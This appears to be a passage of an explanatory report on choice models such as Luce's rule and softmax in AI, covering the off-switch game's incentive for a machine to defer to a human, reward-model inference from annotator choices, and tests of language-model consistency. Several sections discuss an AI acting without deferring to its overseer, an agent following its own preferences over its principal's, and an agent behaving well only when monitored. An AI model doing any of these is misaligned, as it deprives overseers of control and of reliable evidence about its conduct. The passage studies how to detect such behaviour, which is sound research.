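The machine waits only if the human would err less often than the machine would by acting. At β = 1, the human's error rate ε is 27%, so a machine that is 70% sure of its action waits and one that is 80% sure doesn't. A machine that is 95% sure waits only if β is at least 2.9. More capable machines will often be surer of their judgment, so this incentive to defer weakens unless the human's reliability also improves.

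*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a designer can't simply make the machine very uncertain, because it would then defer too often to be of much use.

One advantage of softmax errors is that they become rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.97 and −10 otherwise, so acting is worth 0.67 on average. A softmax human with β = 1 still blocks the good action 27% of the time but almost never allows the terrible one, so waiting is worth 0.71. If the human instead erred 27% of the time whatever the stakes, waiting would be worth only 0.63 and the machine would act alone. The incentive to defer therefore depends on which mistakes the overseer makes as well as how many.

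This advantage disappears if the human can't recognize the terrible case. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, and finds that the machine may then not defer even to a perfectly rational human. Remedies that seem obvious, such as giving the human more information, can make the machine defer less.

Adding a duplicate option can also make a machine more willing to defer to a human while making the human less likely to stop a harmful action. Suppose the approval screen has two buttons that allow the action and one that stops it, and the human applies softmax to the three buttons. At β = 1, the human allows an action worth −1 in 42% of cases, compared with 27% when there is only one approval button. Now take a machine that is 75% sure its action is worth 1, and not −1. Acting without asking is worth 0.50 to it. With one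 approval button, deferring is worth 0.48, so the machine acts. With two, deferring is worth 0.53, so the machine defers.

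## Inferring values from choices: human feedback and tests of AI agents

A choice rule turns values into choice probabilities. Developers and auditors often have to do the reverse and infer values from choices. A developer records which replies people prefer and infers what those people value, and an auditor watches an AI agent choose and infers what it is trying to achieve. Both have to assume a choice rule, usually Luce's.

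### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward models used in KL-penalized training usually learn from pairs. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks x over y with probability

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))),

where r(x) is the reward of reply x. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. This is softmax with β = 1 on menus of two, so if people pick x over y 75% of the time, the model infers a reward gap of ln 3.

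Luce's IIA is an assumption about choices from different menus, but in a softmax model it also restricts choices between pairs. The model predicts the odds of a against c by multiplying the odds of a against b by the odds of b against c, even if the annotators' choices don't follow this rule. The assumption matters even more when a developer applies the same formula to choices from longer lists.

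### Three good replies against one

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. The researchers simulated annotators by asking GPT-4 to pick its favorite answer from a list, with a prompt that favored concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of how many GPT-4 answers were on the list.

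When each of the 800 training lists had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of the choices in new pairs. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The failure doesn't depend on the language models in this experiment, which are old. The next table shows what we would infer using softmax if 70% of annotators want an informative answer and don't mind which one.

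| GPT-4 answers on the list | Share choosing GPT-3.5's answer | Share choosing each GPT-4 answer | Inferred reward advantage of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.25 |

With three GPT-4 answers, the majority splits its choices among them, and each is chosen less often than the GPT-3.5 answer. A softmax model can fit these choices only if it assigns the GPT-3.5 answer a higher reward. Debreu's objection applies here too, but the duplicates distort the inferred values instead of the choices.

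In general, a kind of reply earns a higher reward than its rival only if people choose it at a rate above its share of the list. This penalizes a language model for already writing the kind most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of reply and the language model writes that kind 80% of the time. Among lists of four replies that include both kinds, the preferred kind makes up 66% of the replies on average, but people choose it only 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of this situation, training on enough such lists makes the language model stop writing the preferred kind almost entirely. In a pair with one reply of each kind, each kind's share is always 50%, so the kind that most people prefer earns the higher reward.

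Some training methods fail even with pairs. One, inclusive learning, treats the language model's probability of giving a reply as that reply's Luce weight. Suppose 60% of people prefer any of 10 equivalent replies to any of 100 others. Each of the 10 must then be 1.5 times as probable as each of the 100, so the 10 together get a probability of only 15/115, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long replies, because a longer message can be worded in more ways.

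### Repairing the inference

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have flaws of its own. The obvious conversion counts the chosen answer as beating every other answer on the list, and our own calculation shows that this changes nothing. Annotators choose the GPT-3.5 answer 30% of the time, and it then beats three GPT-4 answers, for an average of 0.9 wins per list. They choose a GPT-4 answer 70% of the time, and it then beats the one GPT-3.5 answer, for an average of 0.7. The odds are still 9 to 7 in favor of GPT-3.5. Asking annotators to rank the whole list does work, because those who want an informative answer place all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer. Comparing each pair in the rankings gives odds of 7 to 3 in favor of GPT-4.

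Near-duplicates can also distort rewards learned from genuine pairs, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. When every pair appears equally often in the data, the standard method ranks replies by their average win rate against all the others, much as the Borda count does in voting. If people prefer a to b 60% of the time, a to c 60% of the time, and b to c 75% of the time, a's win rates add up to 1.20 and b's to 1.15, so a ranks first. Adding a copy of c raises the sums to 1.80 for a and 1.90 for b, so b ranks first, although a majority still prefers a to each of the other replies.

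Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble others in the data, and they prove that it is robust to near-duplicates. If c and its copy each count half, the sums return to 1.20 and 1.15. When they tested both methods on language-model answers to a single prompt, adding near-duplicates changed the standard method's rewards much more than the weighted method's. The weighted method needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of the texts.

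They also prove that when people disagree, pairwise choices don't reveal the average of their rewards, whatever the weighting and even with unlimited data. Suppose one annotator prefers x by 10 units and another prefers y by 10. Their choices split evenly, and the average reward gap is zero. If the first annotator preferred x by 100 units instead, the choices would still split almost exactly evenly, but the average gap would be 45.

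*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single reward scale with a maximal lottery. This is a probability distribution over replies that no other distribution beats in pairwise majority votes, weighted by the size of the majority. In one example, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Across each person's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven times and blue six, so training on average win rates favors red. A maximal lottery always picks blue, because a majority prefers it to each of the other colors.

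Suppose majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red, all by the same margin. The maximal lottery then picks each color a third of the time, and adding an exact copy of red doesn't change the probabilities of blue and green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing family of training methods, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates these lotteries. Their experiments support the predicted advantages over standard training.

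They also credit maximal lotteries with a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but that condition is closer to Arrow's than to Luce's. In the cycle, the lottery on {red, blue} always picks red. Adding green raises blue's probability from 0 to 1/3, which violates both regularity and Luce's IIA. A language model trained this way could start giving a reply it never gave before, just because a third became available. A maximal lottery also gives minorities no weight when a majority prefers one reply to each of the others. If 51% of people prefer one of two replies, it picks that reply every time.

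### An agent that mixes two sets of preferences

IIA violations distort rewards learned from people, but they can also be evidence. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses them to ask whose preferences an AI agent follows when it chooses for someone else. In the Luce Alignment Model, the agent follows the Luce rule of its principal, the person it works for, with probability α, and its own Luce rule otherwise:

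p(x, A) = α × u(x)/U(A) + (1 − α) × v(x)/V(A).

Here u(x) is the principal's weight for action x, v(x) is the agent's own weight, and U(A) and V(A) are the total weights on menu A. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance. Alignment is separate and depends on how similar u and v are. The rule is a mixed logit with two components, so it is regular, but it satisfies Luce's IIA only if α is 0 or 1, or if u and v are proportional.

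For example, suppose α is 0.5, the principal's weights for a, b and c are 8, 1 and 1, and the agent's own weights are 1, 1 and 8.

| Menu | | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | Principal's rule | 0.89 | 0.11 | |
| | Agent's own rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| | Observed mixture | 0.69 | 0.31 | |
| {a, b, c} | Principal's rule | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Agent's own rule | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| | Observed mixture | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

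Adding c raises the odds of a against b from 2.3 to 4.5, although the odds under each rule stay the same. On {a, b}, each rule accounts for half of the choices. On the larger menu, the agent's own rule picks c 80% of the time, so the principal's rule accounts for 82% of the choices of a or b, and the odds move toward the principal's 8 to 1.

If an auditor also knows the principal's choice probabilities, h(x, A), this change reveals α. With A = {a, b, c} and B = {a, b}, let

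D = p(a, A) p(b, B) − p(b, A) p(a, B),

M = p(a, A) h(b, B) + h(a, A) p(b, B) − p(a, B) h(b, A) − h(a, B) p(b, A).

Then α = D/M. D measures how far the agent's odds differ between the two menus, and is zero for any Luce rule. When we substitute the mixture into both formulas, the only terms left are those that combine the two rules. If their sum is X, then D = α(1 − α)X and M = (1 − α)X. In the example, D is 0.068 and M is 0.136, which gives the correct α of 0.5. Subtracting half of the principal's probabilities from the agent's and doubling the result gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the larger menu, which are the agent's own preferences.

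The odds of a against c do not help here, because they are 1 with or without b. The method also fails if the agent's choices match the principal's exactly, because the agent may share the principal's preferences or may have very different ones and comply fully. Suleymanov points out that a small drop in compliance would do little harm in the first case but could do great harm in the second.

### When only the agent's choices are visible

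In ordinary use, nobody records what the principal would have chosen. Suleymanov proves that with four or more actions, the agent's choices alone are nearly always enough to find both sets of weights, but not to tell which set is whose.

To see how, set both rules' weights for a to 1 and guess that one rule's weight for b is κ. For every menu S that contains a and b, compute

g(S) = κ × p(a, S) − p(b, S).

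If κ is right for the principal's rule, that rule chooses b exactly κ times as often as a, so its contribution to g cancels. What remains comes from the agent's own rule and is inversely proportional to V(S), the total of the agent's own weights on that menu. So 1/g(S) is proportional to V(S), and totals have to add up:

1/g({a, b, c, d}) + 1/g({a, b}) = 1/g({a, b, c}) + 1/g({a, b, d}).

On each side, a and b appear twice and c and d appear once. The same argument works if κ is the agent's own weight for b, so both weights solve the equation. The equation can also have a third, false solution. In one of Suleymanov's examples, the true weights for the second action are 2 and 0.8, but 1.34 is also a solution. To eliminate false solutions, the analyst computes the α that each pair of weights implies and keeps the value that is the same for every action.

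The labels remain ambiguous because swapping u with v and α with 1 − α gives the same choice probabilities. An agent that follows its principal 80% of the time is indistinguishable from one that follows its principal 20% of the time, if the agent's and principal's preferences are also swapped. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in the field, to detect an agent that behaves well only when monitored. But the field data alone can't show whether compliance has dropped from 80% to 20%, so the auditor has to know the principal's weights already, for instance from the laboratory.

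An α of exactly one half causes a further problem. Suleymanov's procedure uses α to decide which of an action's weights belongs to which rule, but at one half both matchings imply the same α. In the example with weights (8, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 8), an analyst who compares each action only with action a learns that, relative to a, b has a weight of 1/8 under one rule and 1 under the other, and c has 1/8 and 8. The analyst doesn't learn whether the same rule gives both b and c their lower weights. By this report's own calculation, choices from the menu {b, c} settle this. The agent picks b 31% of the time, but the figure would be 45% under the wrong matching.

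### Innocent causes of the same pattern

The larger problem is that IIA violations have many causes besides divided loyalty. For example, if an agent is indifferent between a and b and treats duplicates correctly, adding b′, a copy of b, doubles the odds of a against b, even though the agent has only one set of preferences.

An auditor who sees only these choices could easily fit the Luce Alignment Model to them. For example, α could be 0.5, with one rule weighting a 100 times as heavily as each copy of b and the other weighting each copy 100 times as heavily as a. This mixture gives 0.5 on every pair and 0.49, 0.25 and 0.25 on the full menu. Only a very large sample would distinguish these probabilities from the agent's true ones of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the auditor might conclude that the agent has a hidden agenda exactly opposed to its principal's. Correlated noise and independent normal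 noise both produce the same kind of pattern.

An auditor who knows the principal's choices can test the Luce Alignment Model. The model requires D/M to be the same for every pair of actions and menus where D isn't zero, and to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the principal follows a Luce rule with equal weights and so picks each option from {a, b, b′} a third of the time. D/M is then exactly 1 for the agent that treats duplicates correctly. A value of 1 would mean full compliance, but the agent's choices differ from the principal's, so the auditor can reject the model.

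The model also assumes that the principal follows Luce's rule. Suleymanov notes that a laboratory can ensure this by generating the principal's choices artificially. Outside the laboratory, an agent that perfectly imitates a real commuter choosing among the red bus, the blue bus and the train would violate IIA and could look misaligned. An IIA violation is therefore a reason to investigate an agent, but it is not evidence of hidden preferences until the auditor has ruled out duplicate options, noise and changes in how the agent scores its options.

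### Consistency in pairwise choices

The mildest test of consistency is transitivity. An agent that usually picks a over b and b over c should usually pick a over c. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models 60,000 choices between pairs of gambles. They compared a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities with two that require transitivity: the condition above and a random utility model for pairs. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons showed clear violations, all from versions trained for chat or instructions.

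Later studies mostly find that transitivity improves with capability. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, finds that models comply better with transitivity and three other axioms of expected utility theory when they reason before answering. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted random utility models to language models' choices and found fewer cycles in larger models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same trend across 20 models, but part of it may come from how models respond to the order of the options. A model that favors whichever option comes first can produce a cycle even if it has no preference among the options themselves. After the study excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for one set of comparisons and −0.25 for another, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

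Models do worse on a stricter test. Suppose a rule adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed values, and more often than not it chooses a over b and b over c. Then its probability of choosing a over c must be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this by having seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. Nearly every combination of model and task violated the condition more than noise could explain, even with the prompt wording and option order held fixed. In one moral dilemma, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

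Chawla and colleagues explain this with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which resembles the Luce Alignment Model but allows more than two components and adds some purely random choice. In many cases, the mixture predicted new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of components ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for the human data. The researchers interpret the components as different value systems that a language model learned from its many sources.

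Separate components are useful for predicting a model's choices, but they may not correspond to separate values. OLMo 3 7B had about 4.9 effective components even when comparing city populations, where there is a right answer and values shouldn't matter. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise and comparisons along several dimensions can also produce cycles. In their tests on artificial data, the method became less reliable with five components.

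### Shopping agents

Shopping experiments test a stronger kind of consistency: whether an agent picks a product that is better in one respect and equal in all others. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an artificial online store that shows eight products in two rows of four. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than its otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 15% and GPT-4o 72%. Larger rating differences reduced the errors.

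Allouah and colleagues then varied positions, prices, ratings and labels at random, with 500 menus in each of eight product categories, and fitted a softmax rule to the choices. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

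In another experiment, coming first had the opposite effect. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and o3, on menus of three products. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points. Having the highest rating raised it by 74 to 98 points, and having the lowest price raised it by 42 to 57.

Neither result tests IIA. The softmax rule that Allouah and colleagues fitted assumes it, and every menu in their store had eight products. Position effects also complicate any test that adds an option, because the new option may move the others.

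### Adding an option

In tests that do change the menu, models have violated IIA even when their pairwise choices were consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. The choices satisfied transitivity and monotonicity almost perfectly. But adding a third investment that was strictly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. It rarely changed which one the model preferred, so the effect showed up in choices only when the two were close in value.

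A language model that answers with a single token follows softmax exactly, as Buchanan and Foster point out, so these violations must come from changes in the scores of the old options.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured this effect with 299,463 calls to a commercial model, jev-1.13.0. The model reads a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They started from menus with the right label and its strongest rival, added a third label, and checked whether the odds between the first two changed. They ran each menu twice to separate real changes from the model's randomness, and also varied the order of the labels.

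Every kind of added label changed the odds. On the two main data sets, which involved sorting customers' requests by intent, adding a label from an unrelated subject typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2, even though that label received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. With 255 labels on the menu, most of them from other subjects, the typical factor was 2.8.

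Paraphrases show how the model handles duplicates. Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, and the next table gives the average change in the log odds of the right one. For comparison, the table includes their results for Kev-4B, which scores each label separately, and a Qwen base model, which reads the whole list before scoring.

| | Against the original wrong label | Against both wrong labels together |
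|---|---|---|
| Predicted by Luce's IIA | 0 | −0.69 |
| Predicted by copy invariance | 0.69 | 0 |
| jev-1.13.0 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Kev-4B | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | −0.01 | −0.43 |

Kev-4B comes close to satisfying Luce's IIA, so adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowers its probability for the right one. Jev-1.13.0 comes closer to copy invariance. Its probability for the right label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas under Luce's IIA it would have fallen to 0.49. But the paraphrase received about a third of the probability that the two wrong labels shared, rather than half. The Qwen model's average in the first column is small because large changes in opposite directions largely cancel. A single added label typically changed its odds by a factor of 2 to 3.

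Decoy effects are less consistent. Adding a label similar to the wrong one made jev-1.13.0 less likely to choose the wrong one and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%. If the model behaved like people in the soda example, the wrong label should have become more attractive. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) did find a decoy effect when language models chose routes for simulated travelers. A toll road that was slower and more expensive than another attracted few travelers but made the better toll road more popular. The models often compared the two toll roads first and identified one as better in both respects, which may explain why the effect appeared there but not when jev-1.13.0 only assigned labels.

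Separate decisions interfered with each other much less than options on the same menu did. When Rajput and colleagues asked jev-1.13.0 up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions in one call, the average probability of the right label changed by less than 0.001. The model therefore passes a test similar to Sandomirskiy and colleagues' axiom about unrelated decisions, but fails Luce's axiom.

This suggests that a developer could avoid menu effects by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Rajput and colleagues tried this, and adding labels then changed the ratio between the old labels' scores by no more than about 2%. But choosing the label with the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing the model the whole menu. With 128 labels, the gap was nearly 16 points (69% against 85%). Comparing the options helps the model choose correctly, so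 a developer who wants constant odds has to accept more mistakes.
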